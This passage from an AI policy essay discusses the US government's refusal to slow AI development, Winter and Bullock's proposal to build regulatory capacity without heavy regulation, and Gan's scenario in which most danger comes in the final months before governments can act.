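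The American government does not currently want a limit. In late September 2026 President Trump said that the United States would not slow down and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. However, the White House has supported outside evaluators and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to China, which would both make a later limit easier to enforce. Companies can't simply agree on a pace among themselves, because some of the coordination Amodei wants is legally difficult without government support.

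Such a government might accept the policy proposed in *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), which is to avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Winter and Bullock argue that some measures reduce risk without noticeably slowing innovation. Training auditors, measuring capability and researching safety productivity would fit this description.

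This is sensible if the preparations are ready in time. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the 18, so a government that waited until the danger was unmistakable would have almost no time to act. If AI starts doing all the software engineering at a leading company and inspectors still can't tell what its computers are being used for, the government won't actually have the options it meant to keep open.
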